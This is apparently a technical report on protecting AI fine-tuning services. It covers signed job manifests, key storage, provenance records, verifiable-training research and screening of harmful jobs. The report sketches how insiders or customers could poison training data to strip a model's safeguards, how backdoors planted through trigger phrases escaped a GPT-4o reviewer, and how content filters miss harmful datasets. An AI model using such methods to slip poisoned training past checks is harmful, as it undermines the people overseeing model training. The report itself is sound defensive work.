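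Before training, software converts text into tokens, the numbered word fragments that a model processes. If the provider does this before the final check of the original file, an insider can alter the converted copy without changing the original file's digest, so the check will still pass. The provider should convert the data after the final check, or compute a digest of the converted copy as soon as it exists and verify that digest in the final check too.

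The provider can delete a single-use number once the start time has passed, because it would then reject the manifest anyway.

### What a missing field allows

If the insurer's manifest gave the training file's name, `claims-october.jsonl`, without a digest, an insider could wait until the head of claims data had approved the job, then save a different file under that name, with a hundred harmful examples among the claims. The signature would still be valid because the name hadn't changed, and the provider would train on the new data. With a digest, the provider would find the mismatch and stop. It would know that the file had changed since signing, but not who changed it.

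An insider can also do damage without changing the data. If the signature doesn't cover the training settings, they can raise the learning rate and weaken the model's safeguards with a dataset that any reviewer would approve. In a reinforcement job, leaving the grader unsigned would be worse still, because the insider could then change which answers training rewards.

Without a single-use number, anybody who gets a copy of the signed submission can send it again. This is probably the least harmful of the three omissions, because the same data and settings should produce much the same model. A repeated job could still add to the insurer's bill, use up its weekly allowance of jobs or recreate a model that the insurer deleted after finding a fault.

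An expiry time alone only shortens the period in which somebody can resubmit a signed job. Amazon usually rejects a signed request that arrives more than five minutes after its timestamp, but *Creating AWS request signatures* (2021) points out that an attacker can still repeat a request within that window. A fine-tuning job may need a window of a day or more, because the approver might sign in the afternoon for a job that starts overnight.

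### What services accept today

Neither OpenAI nor Amazon accepts all the fields in the sample manifest. The Amazon entries come from AWS's *CreateModelCustomizationJob*, which documents fine-tuning on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models.

| Manifest field | OpenAI | Amazon Bedrock |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Required | Required |
| Training data | File identifier, no digest | Storage address, no digest |
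| Validation data | Optional file identifier, no digest | Optional storage address, no digest |
| Grader | Yes, for reinforcement jobs | No separate field |
| Settings | Yes, with "auto" allowed | Yes, depending on the model |
| Submitter | OpenAI records the organization | No separate field; Amazon identifies the sender from the credentials |
| Purpose | No field, but customers can add labels | No field, but customers can add tags |
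| Expiry time | No | No |
| Single-use number | No | Optional request token |

Amazon's request token is mainly for catching accidental repeats. If two requests arrive with the same token, Bedrock ignores the second one without reporting an error. A token inside a signed request would also stop an attacker from repeating that request, but the token is optional.

Of these services, Oracle's comes closest to offering signed submissions. Customers sign their API requests with their own private keys. The signature normally covers the date, the destination and a digest of the request's contents, so changing a training setting in transit invalidates it. But Oracle's sample fine-tuning request identifies the training data only by its file name and location in Oracle's storage, and Oracle doesn't require the signature on a file upload to cover a digest of the contents. A customer can therefore sign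 both the upload and the job without either signature covering the training examples.

A version label doesn't solve this either. An example job record in NVIDIA's *Create Job*, part of the documentation for its fine-tuning software, includes the job's creator and labels the dataset version "main". In most version-control systems, "main" refers to the latest version, so the data can change while the label stays the same.

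OpenAI's customers could build a partial substitute themselves. Each label on a job can hold up to 512 characters, enough for a digest or typical signature of the training file. The customer could later download the file from OpenAI and check it against the label. OpenAI wouldn't do this check before training, so the customer would discover a swapped file only afterwards.

### Where to keep the key

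The simplest arrangement is a key pair that lasts for months or years. Oracle's *Required Keys and OCIDs* describes a setup like this, where the customer keeps the private key and uploads the public one. An automated account can use the key pair at any hour, and the customer doesn't depend on another company to issue certificates. But the private key is a file, and people copy files to places they shouldn't. Oracle recommends adding the line "OCI_API_KEY" to the end of the key file, which makes the key easier to find if somebody publishes it by accident.

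A company can instead store the key in a device that signs manifests but never releases the key. This could be a small token plugged into the engineer's laptop or a larger module in a data centre. An attacker who controls the laptop may still be able to get signatures from the device, but can't make any more after losing access. Requiring a touch for each signature helps, but most small tokens have no screen, so malicious software could still show the engineer one manifest and send another to the token.

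The third option requires no long-term key storage. Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, issues short-lived certificates tied to a login, and the same method would work for manifests. Sigstore's *Security model* describes the process. The signing program creates a key pair in the computer's memory, and the engineer logs in through an account with a company such as Google or GitHub. A Sigstore service called Fulcio then issues a certificate linking the public key to that account. The program signs the file, records the signature and certificate in a public log called Rekor, and discards the private key. The certificates typically last around ten minutes, according to the consultancy Improving.

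This leaves a thief much less to steal. *We sign code now* (2022), by Trail of Bits, a security company that has worked with these tools, explains that the key never leaves memory and is never reused. The weak point becomes the login, because anyone who takes over the engineer's account can get a genuine certificate in the engineer's name, and the provider will accept it.

Automated accounts can also get these certificates, by using a machine's identity in place of a person's login. If the insurer's job-submission server has such an identity, an attacker who breaks into it can sign as that server. No choice of key prevents this, so a person should approve any important job.

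For a company with a well-protected central login, short-lived certificates are probably the best default. Hardware makes sense for the few people who approve sensitive jobs. A key file is hard to recommend except for low-risk jobs from customers who can't manage the alternatives.

### Signing logs

Rekor's log is append-only, which means that Sigstore can add entries but can't change old ones without detection. Rekor uses a structure called a Merkle tree, which combines the entries' digests in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until only one digest is left. Any change to an old entry would change the final digest, which Rekor signs and outsiders can save for comparison.

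A provider may check a signature hours after its ten-minute certificate has expired, so it needs evidence that the engineer signed while the certificate was valid. The time in Rekor's log also provides that evidence. It is more trustworthy than the date on the engineer's computer, where a thief could turn the clock back. According to Sigstore, Rekor's operator could more easily fake a timestamp over a short period, so Sigstore uses additional signed timestamps to make that harder.

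Fulcio logs every certificate it issues, but this doesn't prevent misuse unless users check the log for certificates they didn't request. With ordinary software, a developer who notices a false signature a day later can still warn people not to install the program, but a fine-tuning job might have finished by then. The provider could instead notify the responsible person about every signed job and wait an hour before starting it.

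A fully public log would also reveal too much for many companies. Competitors could see how often the insurer trains models and which employees sign the jobs, even if the log contained only the manifests' digests. A private log would hide this, but the provider could rewrite it. As a compromise, the provider could publish only the log's final digest each day and give customers signed receipts for their own entries. VAMP's ledger issues similar receipts, which let people verify an entry without consulting the ledger.

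### Revoking a key

When the insurer reports a stolen key, the provider has to stop accepting it. This is hard for public software, because millions of computers may check signatures and all of them need to learn about the theft. Sigstore's documentation says that revoking long-term certificates "doesn't scale well", and Sigstore uses short-lived certificates largely to avoid it. The task is easier for a fine-tuning provider, which does all the checking itself and so needs only one up-to-date list of keys.

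Jobs that the provider received before the report are harder to handle because the thief may have signed some of them. The provider can't rely on the dates in the manifests, since the thief could have written those too. It should cancel every queued job signed with the stolen key and ask the insurer to sign the genuine ones again. This would delay some genuine jobs, but usually not by much.

Short-lived certificates remove the need to revoke keys. If the engineer leaves the insurer, though, the company must still close the engineer's login and the provider must update the allowlist. Otherwise the engineer can keep getting new certificates.

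### Approval by two people

Some attackers are authorized to sign jobs. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) cites the case of an intern who sabotaged AI models at ByteDance. A single signature wouldn't stop an insider who submits a malicious job under their own name, but the provider or the insider's company could require a second person to sign the same manifest.

Both people have to sign the same bytes. If the engineer changes the dataset after the head of claims data signs, the dataset's digest changes and the earlier approval no longer applies. The provider also has to count people rather than keys, because an engineer with a laptop key and a backup key could otherwise approve a job twice. An automated account can prepare the manifest but shouldn't count as an approver.

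The second approver cannot judge a job from a 64-character digest, so the signing tool should open the file that matches the digest, show what has changed since the last approved job and display the settings in plain language. Even then, somebody who approves ten jobs a day may stop reading them, so it would be sensible to require two signatures only for reinforcement jobs, new kinds of data and the most capable base models.

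Sigstore uses a related safeguard for the keys on which its whole system depends, though not for individual signatures. It divides responsibility for those keys among five keyholders from different companies and academic institutions. A fine-tuning provider could likewise require more than one person to approve changes to a customer's list of approved signers. Otherwise, one dishonest administrator could add a fake colleague and then supply both signatures.

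### Company staff and outside customers

A company that fine-tunes models for its own use can fairly easily require its staff to sign their jobs. Staff already log in through the same system, the company manages their computers, and it can build signing into the one tool that starts jobs. If somebody loses a key, the IT department already knows who they are and can replace it.

A provider would have to support all the computers, login systems and programming languages that outside customers use, and it would lose business whenever a technical fault blocked an honest customer. *Creating AWS request signatures* explains that adding an ordinary access token to a request is trivial, but calculating a signature requires a cryptographic library and a fair amount of code. Most developers need Amazon's own software to do it.

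Amazon and Oracle nevertheless have many outside customers who sign requests. Amazon's tools sign automatically, and Oracle publishes sample code in eight languages. So the mathematics isn't much of an obstacle if the provider supplies good software. Making the signature mean that somebody approved the job is much harder. An automatic signature shows that a program had access to the key, but quite possibly nobody at the company looked at the dataset.

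A provider could begin by letting each organization choose whether to require signatures. The setting would have to cover the whole account, because if customers could choose for each job, a thief with an API key would send an unsigned one. Once the insurer turned the setting on, the provider would reject every unsigned job from its account. Turning it off should require signatures from two people, because otherwise the thief could turn it off before submitting a job.

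### Checking large files quickly

Computing digests of very large files could slow training down. Ordinary signing software reads a file from start to finish on a computer's main processor, which took up to 26 seconds for GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters. Gan and Ghodsi built Sentry, a research prototype, to compute digests on GPUs, the chips that train most AI models.

For models, Sentry divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, computes many digests at once and combines them in a Merkle tree. It then signs the result using Sigstore's format. Datasets need a different method because training usually shuffles the examples. Sentry computes a digest h for each example and adds them together:

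D = h(x₁) + h(x₂) + ... + h(xₙ) (mod q)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the examples, and "mod q" means that each part of the sum wraps around at a fixed limit. Addition gives the same result in any order, so shuffling the examples doesn't change D. Sentry can also keep a separate sum for each source when a dataset combines data from several suppliers.

Sentry computed model digests up to 269 times faster than the main processor using the SHA-3 method. With SHA-256, for which modern processors have special instructions, the largest speedup on the same GPU was 30 times. Sentry checked datasets up to 180 times faster, but when Gan and Ghodsi measured the whole process of loading and preparing data, the speedup was at most 27 times for an image dataset and 10 times for a text dataset.

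The remaining overhead was modest. With small batches of text, authentication took 5% of the data-processing time on Sentry, compared with 76% on the main processor. For images, the figures were 13% and 41%. Signing one model digest took about 9 milliseconds. The tests used 50,000 tiny images, about 40,000 short texts and models no larger than GPT2-XL, so they don't show how Sentry would perform on the much larger models that commercial providers host.

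Most fine-tuning datasets probably don't need this technology. GPT2-XL took up about 8.6 gigabytes in these tests, so even the slowest result was roughly 330 megabytes a second. At that speed, a 100-megabyte training file would take about a third of a second, while a 200-gigabyte base model would take around ten minutes. A GPU is therefore easier to justify for the base model. With one, the provider could check each time it loaded the weights that nobody had replaced the model.

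Sentry's dataset check also comes too late for the design described here. It adds up the digests as batches arrive for training, so it can't check the total until the first full pass has ended, when the model has already learned from the data. A provider that used Sentry this way would have to withhold every saved copy of the model until the check succeeded. It would also have to make sure the digests covered the answers as well as the prompts. Gan and Ghodsi compute the digest from the pixels in their image example, and the same approach in fine-tuning could miss changes made only to the answers.

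### When the customer is the attacker

A malicious customer can also sign a harmful job, and the job will pass every check on its origin. A provider that treats a valid signature as evidence of good intentions makes the attack easier.

If the customer signs the job and the provider stores only public keys, the customer can't easily claim that one of the provider's employees invented the job or changed the data. The customer can still claim that somebody stole their key, but this is less convincing if two people signed with separate devices.

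The digest can also help the provider find repeat attempts. If the provider suspends a customer for submitting a harmful dataset and a new account later uploads the same file, it can match the digests immediately and investigate both accounts. Changing one character in the file changes the digest, so this search will catch only careless attackers.

Signing can reasonably replace some checks on where a job came from. If the insurer submits a job at three in the morning with two valid signatures, the provider may not need to call to ask whether the job is genuine. The provider should still screen the data and test the finished model.

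## Recording where the data and the model came from

The insurer's signed manifest sets out what the provider should do and shows which training file the head of claims data approved. A provenance record should add where the 10,000 claims in the file came from, who cleaned them and which version of the training software the provider ran. Because the record describes what people and machines actually did, nobody can complete it until training has finished.

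Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, list six kinds of training claim that a company could record. They cover the data and its versions, the code, the supporting software, the settings, the hardware, and the run itself, including its times and a digest of the finished model. The list has no separate entry for the base model, which a fine-tuning record can't do without. Adding the base model and the preparation of the data gives the insurer a record like this:

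| Field | Example | Who knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Data sources | 9,400 claims from the insurer's archive and 600 invented claims from a supplier | Insurer |
| Data versions | Digests of both sources and of the final file | Insurer; the provider can recompute the last one |
| Transformations | A script, with its digest, that removes names and duplicate claims | Insurer |
| Training code and settings | Exact version of the training program, three passes, batch size 16, seed 42 | Provider |
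| Software and hardware | Library versions, chip type, driver version | Provider |
| Base model | Dated identifier and digest of the weights | Provider |
| Run | Start and end times, digest of the training log | Provider |
| Finished model | Digest of the new weights | Provider |

Neither side could fill in this table alone. The insurer doesn't have the weights, and the provider receives only the final file.

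The transformations are easy to leave out because they happen before anyone creates a job. But a script that removes names could also rewrite answers. If the insurer keeps the original export and the script, a reviewer can rerun the script and check whether the output has the same digest. This works only if the script gives the same result every time, so any random shuffling needs a recorded seed.

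Recording when each fine-tuning job ran helps the provider trace problems later. If it discovers that an intruder had access to its training machines for nine days in June, it can use the run times to find the affected models.

### Tying a record to a file

A record that sits in a separate document can easily end up beside the wrong model. in-toto, an open-source project for recording how people produce software, prevents this by putting a digest of the file inside the record. in-toto's *Statement layer specification* sets out four parts:

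| Part | What it holds | In the insurer's case |
|---|---|---|
| `_type` | The version of the in-toto format | Version 1 |
| `subject` | The name and digest of each file that the claims are about | The claims sorter and the digest of its weights |
| `predicateType` | The kind of claims that follow | A fine-tuning record |
| `predicate` | The claims themselves | The fields in the first table |

An outer layer carries the signature. Anyone who receives the model can compute its digest, compare it with the one under `subject`, check the signature and then read the claims. If someone copies a good record onto a bad model, the digests won't match. The in-toto Go library has specific errors for a statement that lacks a subject or a digest.

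The format lets the signer put anything in the `predicate`. A signed claim that the data came from the insurer's archive shows who made the claim, but a reviewer still has to decide whether to believe it.

### Refusing files with poor records

Companies often collect provenance records but never check them. Tan and colleagues propose a gate that every model or other file must pass before it enters a trusted environment for training, further fine-tuning or deployment. The gate would verify in-toto attestations signed through Sigstore, then allow, block or quarantine the file and record the reason.

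To make that decision, the gate would also need claims about the release. These cover the file's identity and format, whether it contains custom code, the results of malware scans and basic tests, and the permissions it needs, such as network access. Each claim corresponds to something the gate can enforce. For example, if a model is released with a claim that it needs no network access, the company can run it without any.

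In the paper's worked example, a team downloads a model from a public site to fine-tune it. The model has no known signer, and its file format can run hidden code when software opens it. The gate scans the file without opening it normally and quarantines it. The supplier can then repackage the model in a safer format or provide the missing signature. If the company has the tools, it can also open the file on an isolated machine and block the file if it tries to contact the internet.

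This four-page position paper presents a design for the gate, without test results. Tan and colleagues plan to test it on three kinds of threat: a compromised software package, malicious files from a public model site, and models with backdoors, meaning hidden behaviour set off by a rare phrase. They would count an attack step as covered if it triggers at least one of the gate's rules. A gate that quarantined everything would score perfectly on that measure, so they also plan to measure how often the gate stops harmless files, which will be more informative.

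A fine-tuning provider could use such a gate twice, on a job's inputs and again on the finished model. Quarantine seems the right default for missing records, because most honest customers today have no signed provenance, and blocking all of them would leave the provider with few customers.

### Two fine-tunes in a row

OpenAI lets customers start a job from a model they have already fine-tuned. Suppose a contractor trains a base model in March on the insurer's old customer-service chats, to teach it the company's tone. The contractor adds 1,000 examples from a public collection, and 100 of those teach the model to answer harmful requests. In October the claims team picks this model as the starting point for its claims sorter.

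| | March job | October job |
|---|---|---|
| Submitter | Contractor | Claims engineer |
| Starting model | Provider's base model, digest 41b7 | House-tone model, digest c9e2 |
| Data | 5,000 chats and 1,000 public examples | 10,000 harmless claims |
| Finished model | House-tone model, digest c9e2 | Claims sorter, digest 5a0f |
| Digest of the earlier job's record | None | 8d36 |

A reviewer who opens only the October record finds clean data, ordinary settings and a trusted engineer's signature, all accurately recorded. The claims sorter may still answer harmful requests, because the October data includes no examples that would train it to refuse them again. Testing the finished model might reveal the problem, but the reviewer would then waste time searching the claims for the cause. With the whole chain, the reviewer can see that the October job started from c9e2, trace that to the March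 job that produced it, and read about the public examples.

The last row protects the chain. If the contractor gets into the provider's system in November and deletes the public examples from the March record, that record's digest will no longer be 8d36. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a research prototype with this kind of link, in which each new record includes the digests of the records for all its inputs.

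Every fine-tuned model has at least two parents, a starting model and a dataset, and the dataset may have several parents of its own, so the word "chain" is slightly misleading. The media industry already handles this with C2PA, a standard for recording the origin of photos and other files. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) explains that a C2PA record lists a file's source files as "ingredients". If the ingredients have records too, the records form a graph like a family tree.

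These links point backwards, from a model to its ancestors. When the provider learns in December that somebody poisoned the public collection, it needs to search forwards for every model descended from that collection. An index of jobs by dataset digest and starting model would make that search quick. The provider should keep the March record even if the insurer deletes the March model, because otherwise the search would miss later models built on it. The October record also has to identify which copy of the March model the job used, since OpenAI keeps usable copies from the last three passes through the data.

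### Who vouches for the record

The submitter's own statement is the weakest evidence. The provider has to start with it because only the insurer knows how it assembled its data, but a signed statement can still be false. Spoczynski and colleagues list this as a threat to their system, since a company that produces data or models may omit or misdescribe things in its declarations.

The provider's log is better evidence of everything that happens after the upload, because the provider knows directly which file it read, which weights it loaded and when training ended. But an insider may be able to alter the log, and outsiders have to trust the provider about its contents. Popular tools for tracking training runs, such as Weights and Biases, record a lot of detail but usually don't authenticate it, according to Spoczynski and colleagues. An append-only log like Sigstore's would reveal later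 changes, but not an entry that was false from the start.

Stronger evidence would let someone check that a computation ran as the record describes. Researchers have tried to provide it with secure hardware, mathematical proofs and test phrases hidden in the data.

#### Secure hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor. It shields a running program even from the machine's owner, and it can sign a statement of which software it loaded. Atlas, from Intel Labs, runs training inside Intel's version of this environment. Before training, it computes digests of all the inputs and checks them against known good values. It tracks the settings and weights during the run, then signs a record with a key that the hardware generated. A verifier later checks the signatures and digests, the hardware's statement about the software, and as much of the model's ancestry as its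 policy requires.

Spoczynski and colleagues tried Atlas on BERT, a 2018 language model that is tiny by current standards, and on text-ranking models built from Gemma-2B and MiniCPM-2B. Atlas added less than 8% to training time, though they call the measurements preliminary. They assume that the hardware has no known flaws and that whoever runs the log is honest, and they exclude physical attacks on the machines. The biggest gap is in the GPUs. Atlas protects data moving between the main processor and the GPU, but support for secure hardware on GPUs was still patchy when they wrote.

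Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, found a much larger slowdown when they ran a whole training job inside secure hardware. A small image model took 211 seconds instead of 7, and the larger language models didn't fit into the 16 gigabytes of protected memory. The slowdown was probably larger because they compared a secure main processor with a GPU, while Spoczynski and colleagues ran at least one of their cases on ordinary Intel processors. The larger slowdown is the more relevant figure for a provider that trains on GPUs.

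Jin and colleagues therefore built AFTUNE, which trains on normal GPUs and uses secure hardware only for spot checks afterwards. It divides a training run into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model and a few training steps. During training, the provider sends the customer digests of the values that enter and leave each block. The customer, who never sees the weights, later picks some blocks to check. The secure hardware recomputes them and compares the results, allowing for small rounding differences.

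If a dishonest provider has tampered with a share ρ of the blocks and the customer checks m of them at random, the chance of catching it is roughly

P ≈ 1 − (1 − ρ)ᵐ

If 10% of the blocks have been altered, checking ten at random has a 65% chance of finding at least one of them, and checking about 44 raises that to 99%. Random checks are poor at finding a single altered block among a thousand. For poisoned data, Jin and colleagues recommend checking the block that reads the data at every step.

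In tests on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, AFTUNE made full fine-tuning take 14% to 36% longer, and each spot check took 21 to 84 seconds. Storage may be the bigger obstacle. Even the setting that used the least storage for the Llama model needed 131 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples. Three passes through the insurer's 10,000 claims would therefore produce nearly two terabytes of audit data for a training file that might be a few megabytes.

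#### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone verify that a statement is true without learning anything else. Here the statement is that a given model came from training a known base model on a particular dataset with particular settings. The verifier doesn't need to see the data or trust any special hardware.

Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, describe such a system. Before training, the trainer publishes digests that fix the base model, the dataset and a manifest of settings, data licences and preparation code. For every training step, the trainer then proves that the examples came from the dataset and that the software updated the weights correctly. Each step also extends a chain of digests:

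h₍ₜ₊₁₎ = H(hₜ ‖ H(Δₜ) ‖ ηₜ ‖ metaₜ)

H computes a digest, Δₜ is the change to the weights at step t, ηₜ is the learning rate, metaₜ holds details such as the step number, and ‖ joins values. Skipping or reordering a step breaks the chain. Finally, the software combines all the step proofs into one.

To keep this affordable, the system mainly covers LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains two small matrices beside them. A setting called rank controls the size of these matrices. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million weights, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 65,536.

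Akgül and colleagues report that proving one training step took 16.8 seconds at rank 8 and 31.2 seconds at rank 16, on a server with several GPUs. Checking the final proof took less than 0.2 seconds. The model became slightly worse at predicting text because proofs require simplified arithmetic. One of their datasets had 200,000 examples, or 3,125 steps at 64 examples each, so proving the steps one after another at rank 8 would take nearly 15 hours.

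These numbers need independent confirmation. The paper names no base model, gives no parameter count, and misnames researchers behind one of the main earlier systems. According to *vTune*, by Zhang, Pal and colleagues, that system needed 15 minutes per step for a model with only about 10 million parameters. Restricting the proof to LoRA should help a great deal, but it's hard to tell whether it explains such a large improvement.

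#### Planted test phrases

vTune needs no cooperation from the provider. The customer takes a few training examples, adds an unusual phrase to the end of each prompt and puts another unusual phrase at the start of each answer. After training, the customer sends the model about ten of the altered prompts. If it replies with the planted phrase, it must have trained on at least some of the customer's data, because an untrained model would almost never produce that phrase by chance.

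Zhang and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2B and on Llama 2 7B and 13B, using seven datasets. The planted examples usually made up about 0.5% of the data and added about 1% to the provider's work. Most models returned the phrase more than 90% of the time. The worst result was 36%, for Llama 2 7B on Japanese news summaries, well above the 10% the test required. The method also worked through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, where GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo returned the phrase every time.

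The test can't show how many steps the provider ran or whether it used LoRA when the customer paid for full fine-tuning. It may also miss a provider that trains on only part of the data. Zhang and colleagues calculate that with 50 planted examples among 10,000, and a test that requires half of them to work, a provider would have to train on about half the data for an even chance of passing. A smaller share may be enough, because they also found that a model could learn the phrase from as few as five examples, which is about how many a random tenth of the data would contain.

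vTune poses a problem for anyone reviewing jobs because it plants a phrase that changes the model's answer, which is technically a backdoor, though a harmless one. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to look for the backdoor in the training data, it failed in ten of eleven tests. Customers need the backdoor to stay hidden for the test to work, but the same secrecy could also help someone plant a harmful one.

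#### Who is protected from whom

| System | Models tested | Reported cost | Who checks whom | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | BERT; ranking models built on two small language models | Under 8% longer training | Customer or auditor checks the provider and its suppliers | Sound hardware, honest log operator |
| AFTUNE | Language models with 8 and 14 billion parameters | 14–36% longer for full fine-tuning, plus storage | Customer checks the provider | Sound hardware, public digest of the base model |
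| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | Not named | 17–31 seconds of proving per step | Customer, platform or auditor checks the trainer | Sound proof system, digests fixed before training |
| vTune | Models with 2 to 13 billion parameters, plus two from OpenAI | About 1% more work | Customer checks the provider | Provider can't find the planted examples |

Most of this research is about checking whether the provider is honest, for example whether it ran the training it charged for. A provider worried about harmful jobs already knows what its own machines did, but wants to know what the customer did before submitting the job.

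The provider can still get some use out of these systems. Atlas could expose an insider who tampers with a job, because its design assumes that some of the provider's staff may be malicious. AFTUNE could help an honest provider answer a customer who claims that it trained the model incorrectly. A zero-knowledge proof would help most when a customer fine-tunes an open model on its own computers and then asks the provider to host it or train it further. The customer would give the proof, and the provider could check the March job without having run it.

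All four are research prototypes. In 2025, Balan and colleagues knew of no complete system that could verify a model from its raw data to its answers.

### Accurate records of harmful data

A customer who wants a model without safeguards can truthfully report that the dataset has 300 examples, that the customer's own staff wrote them, that no transformations were applied, and that training will take three passes. The provider's log will match these answers, and a zero-knowledge proof would show beyond reasonable doubt that the provider trained the model on exactly those 300 harmful examples. Tan and colleagues accept this limit and note that integrity checks can't rule out backdoors.

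Proofs about categories of data have a related weakness. Akgül and colleagues show how a trainer could prove that medical examples made up no more than 5% of each pass. The proof relies on a label attached to each example, so it will still be accepted if somebody labels a medical example as general conversation.

Accidental harm can also come with excellent records: Alpaca, the public collection that weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards, has a known origin.

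A good record can still help a reviewer choose which files to read, because an unexplained source is a reason to read the file.

### Checking a source without keeping the data

The provider has to read the insurer's data to train on it, but the insurer may not want the provider to keep thousands of people's insurance claims afterwards. The provider can check some statements about sources during the job and then delete the data.

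The source of the 600 invented claims is the easiest part to record. The supplier signs an attestation containing the digest of its file, and the insurer uploads that file separately from its own claims. The provider computes the file's digest, compares it with the one in the attestation, merges the files and trains the model. After deleting the data, the provider keeps the attestation and a note that the digests matched.

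If the supplier's file held 5,000 claims and the insurer used only 600 of them, the digests won't match. The supplier could instead sign the top digest of a Merkle tree, the structure Sigstore uses for its log. For each claim it uses, the insurer would supply up to 13 other digests from the tree, enough to recompute the top one. The provider could then confirm that all 600 claims came from the supplier without seeing the other 4,400.

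Editing is harder to handle. C2PA has the same difficulty with photos. Cropping a picture invalidates the camera's signature, and Balan and colleagues point out that letting the editing software sign the new version means trusting that software. If the insurer removes names from the supplier's claims before uploading them, the provider can no longer match them to the original file. The provider could solve this by running the insurer's script itself on the original file and recording the digests before and after.

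Nobody outside the insurer can confirm the origin of the 9,400 archive claims, so the provider can only ensure that the insurer can't change its account later. Keeping a plain digest of each claim would do that, but it might leak information. A short record such as "windscreen, approved, £400" has few possible variations, so somebody who obtained the digest could try them all until one matched.

A cryptographic commitment avoids this by mixing in a long random number r:

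c = SHA-256(r ‖ x)

Here x is the claim. Nobody without r can work out x by guessing, and the insurer can't later find a different claim that produces the same c. The provider should compute c itself from the data it is about to use, so that the insurer can't commit to one set of claims and train on another. The provider then deletes x and r and keeps only c. If a dispute arises, the insurer gives x and r to an auditor, who checks them against c.

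With vTune, the insurer could also commit to its planted phrases before the job and reveal them after its test. The provider would then have evidence that a suspicious phrase was part of the test, though it would still need to check that the phrase did nothing harmful.

All of this depends on the insurer keeping its copy. The contract could require the insurer to keep it for as long as the model is in use, although privacy law may require some claims to be deleted sooner. If each claim has a separate commitment, an auditor could still check the remaining claims.

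## Reviewing unsigned and unusual jobs

A busy provider can't have a person read every dataset, so it must choose which jobs to review closely. The procedure described here is a proposal, though some of its steps are already in use. The provider sorts incoming jobs, screens their data, tests each trained model before anyone can call it, and passes doubtful cases to a person. It then approves, restricts, holds or rejects the model.

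In a hypothetical case, a translation agency has fine-tuned six models in two years, all to answer tourists' questions in French or German, and it signed the last four jobs. On a Sunday night, an unsigned job arrives from its account. The dataset has 6,000 questions and answers in Kashmiri, a language the provider rarely sees, and the agency names a source for only 2,000 of them. The learning rate is twice the agency's usual one. The agency has not turned on the setting that requires signatures, so the provider does not reject the job immediately.

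### Sorting the queue

An invalid signature should stop a job, but a missing one means much less while signing is voluntary. If a customer has never signed anything, the provider learns nothing new from another unsigned job. The translation agency signed four jobs in a row and then stopped signing. The provider would see this if a thief had the agency's API key but not its signing key, or if a new employee didn't have a signing key yet.

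| Signal | Why it might matter | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Missing signature from a customer who usually signs | The sender may not have the signing key | Proposal only |
| Short account history | The provider has no earlier jobs to compare | Proposal only, though OpenAI and Microsoft use account history to control access |
| Gap in the provenance record | Nobody has explained where some of the data came from | Proposal only |
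| Change in language, size, purpose or base model | Somebody else may be using the account | Proposal only |
| Several recent jobs that failed safety checks | The customer may be adjusting the data until a job passes | Proposal only |
| Unusually high learning rate | Higher rates generally weaken safeguards more | Published evidence of the damage, but not of how well this identifies harmful jobs |
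| Encoded or unreadable text | A content filter may miss its meaning | Published: auditing agents have caught such jobs in experiments |

Researchers don't appear to have tested signatures, account history, provenance gaps or changes in a customer's habits as ways to find harmful fine-tuning jobs. The auditing agents that Egler and colleagues built received only the names of the two models and the training file, so their study can't show whether information about the submitter would have helped.

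A provider could start with this rule: jobs with none of these signals get the ordinary checks, jobs with one or two also go to an auditing agent, and jobs with three or more go to both an agent and a person. These thresholds are guesses. The agency's job has four signals: the missing signature, the unexplained data, the new language and the learning rate.

The provider should also put a random sample, perhaps one in fifty, of the jobs without signals through the full review. Otherwise, a customer who signs harmful jobs and keeps regular habits might never face more than the ordinary checks. The provider could also use the sample to test the signals. If harmful jobs are as common in the sample as among the flagged jobs, the provider should stop using those signals.

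### Screening the data

The provider starts with the checks that take the least work. It can compare the file's digest with the digests of files from suspended accounts and check whether the examples fit the stated purpose. It then runs a content filter.

Microsoft runs its filter while it imports the data. If the data fails, the customer gets a message naming the categories, such as violence or self-harm, and doesn't pay for the job. Customers can't change the thresholds, even if they have set up their own content filters. Microsoft announced this check for GPT-4 fine-tuning, and its documentation covers only GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, so it isn't clear whether the same thresholds apply to GPT-5 jobs.

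Filters like this can miss harmful jobs almost completely. Egler and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation model on the datasets behind eight harmful jobs, and it flagged nothing in most of them. Two datasets had more flagged examples because the researchers had built them partly from HelpSteer, a public collection in which the filter flags 10.75% of examples. One of the flagged passages was a harmless reflection on death. In the dataset where 1% of the examples were harmful, the filter flagged none of the harmful ones.

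A filter is still worth running because it takes few resources and stops careless attackers before training starts. But reviewers shouldn't dismiss other warning signs just because the filter finds nothing.

In the agency's case, the filter finds nothing. The provider doesn't know how well the filter works in Kashmiri, so it also translates 200 randomly chosen examples into English. These examples are about hotels, buses and festivals, though some of the answers are garbled. A sample of 200 would probably miss a handful of harmful examples among 6,000, so the provider trains the model but lets only the testing software access it.

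### Testing the trained model

OpenAI's tests of finished models are the best documented in use. The 13 categories include hate, propaganda, violence, sexual content and sensitive data, as well as those already mentioned. OpenAI doesn't publish the pass thresholds or the number of test prompts, but it tells the customer which categories the model failed and suggests using the results to improve the data. This helps an honest customer fix a problem, but it also shows a dishonest one where to make changes.

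OpenAI also advises customers to run their own evaluations, since its tests may not cover their particular use. OpenAI is closing its Evals platform, so customers will need other software to do this. Existing evaluations become read-only on 31 October 2026, and the platform shuts down on 30 November.

Microsoft's simulated conversations follow the approach it uses to test its base models. If a fine-tuned model fails, the customer learns which categories of harm caused the failure and doesn't pay for the training. Microsoft's *safety evaluations transparency note* describes a related service for testing customers' applications. One version of GPT-4o attacks the application to produce test conversations, and another labels the risk in each as very low, low, medium or high. Microsoft's fine-tuning check may work similarly, because it uses the company's built-in safety metrics.

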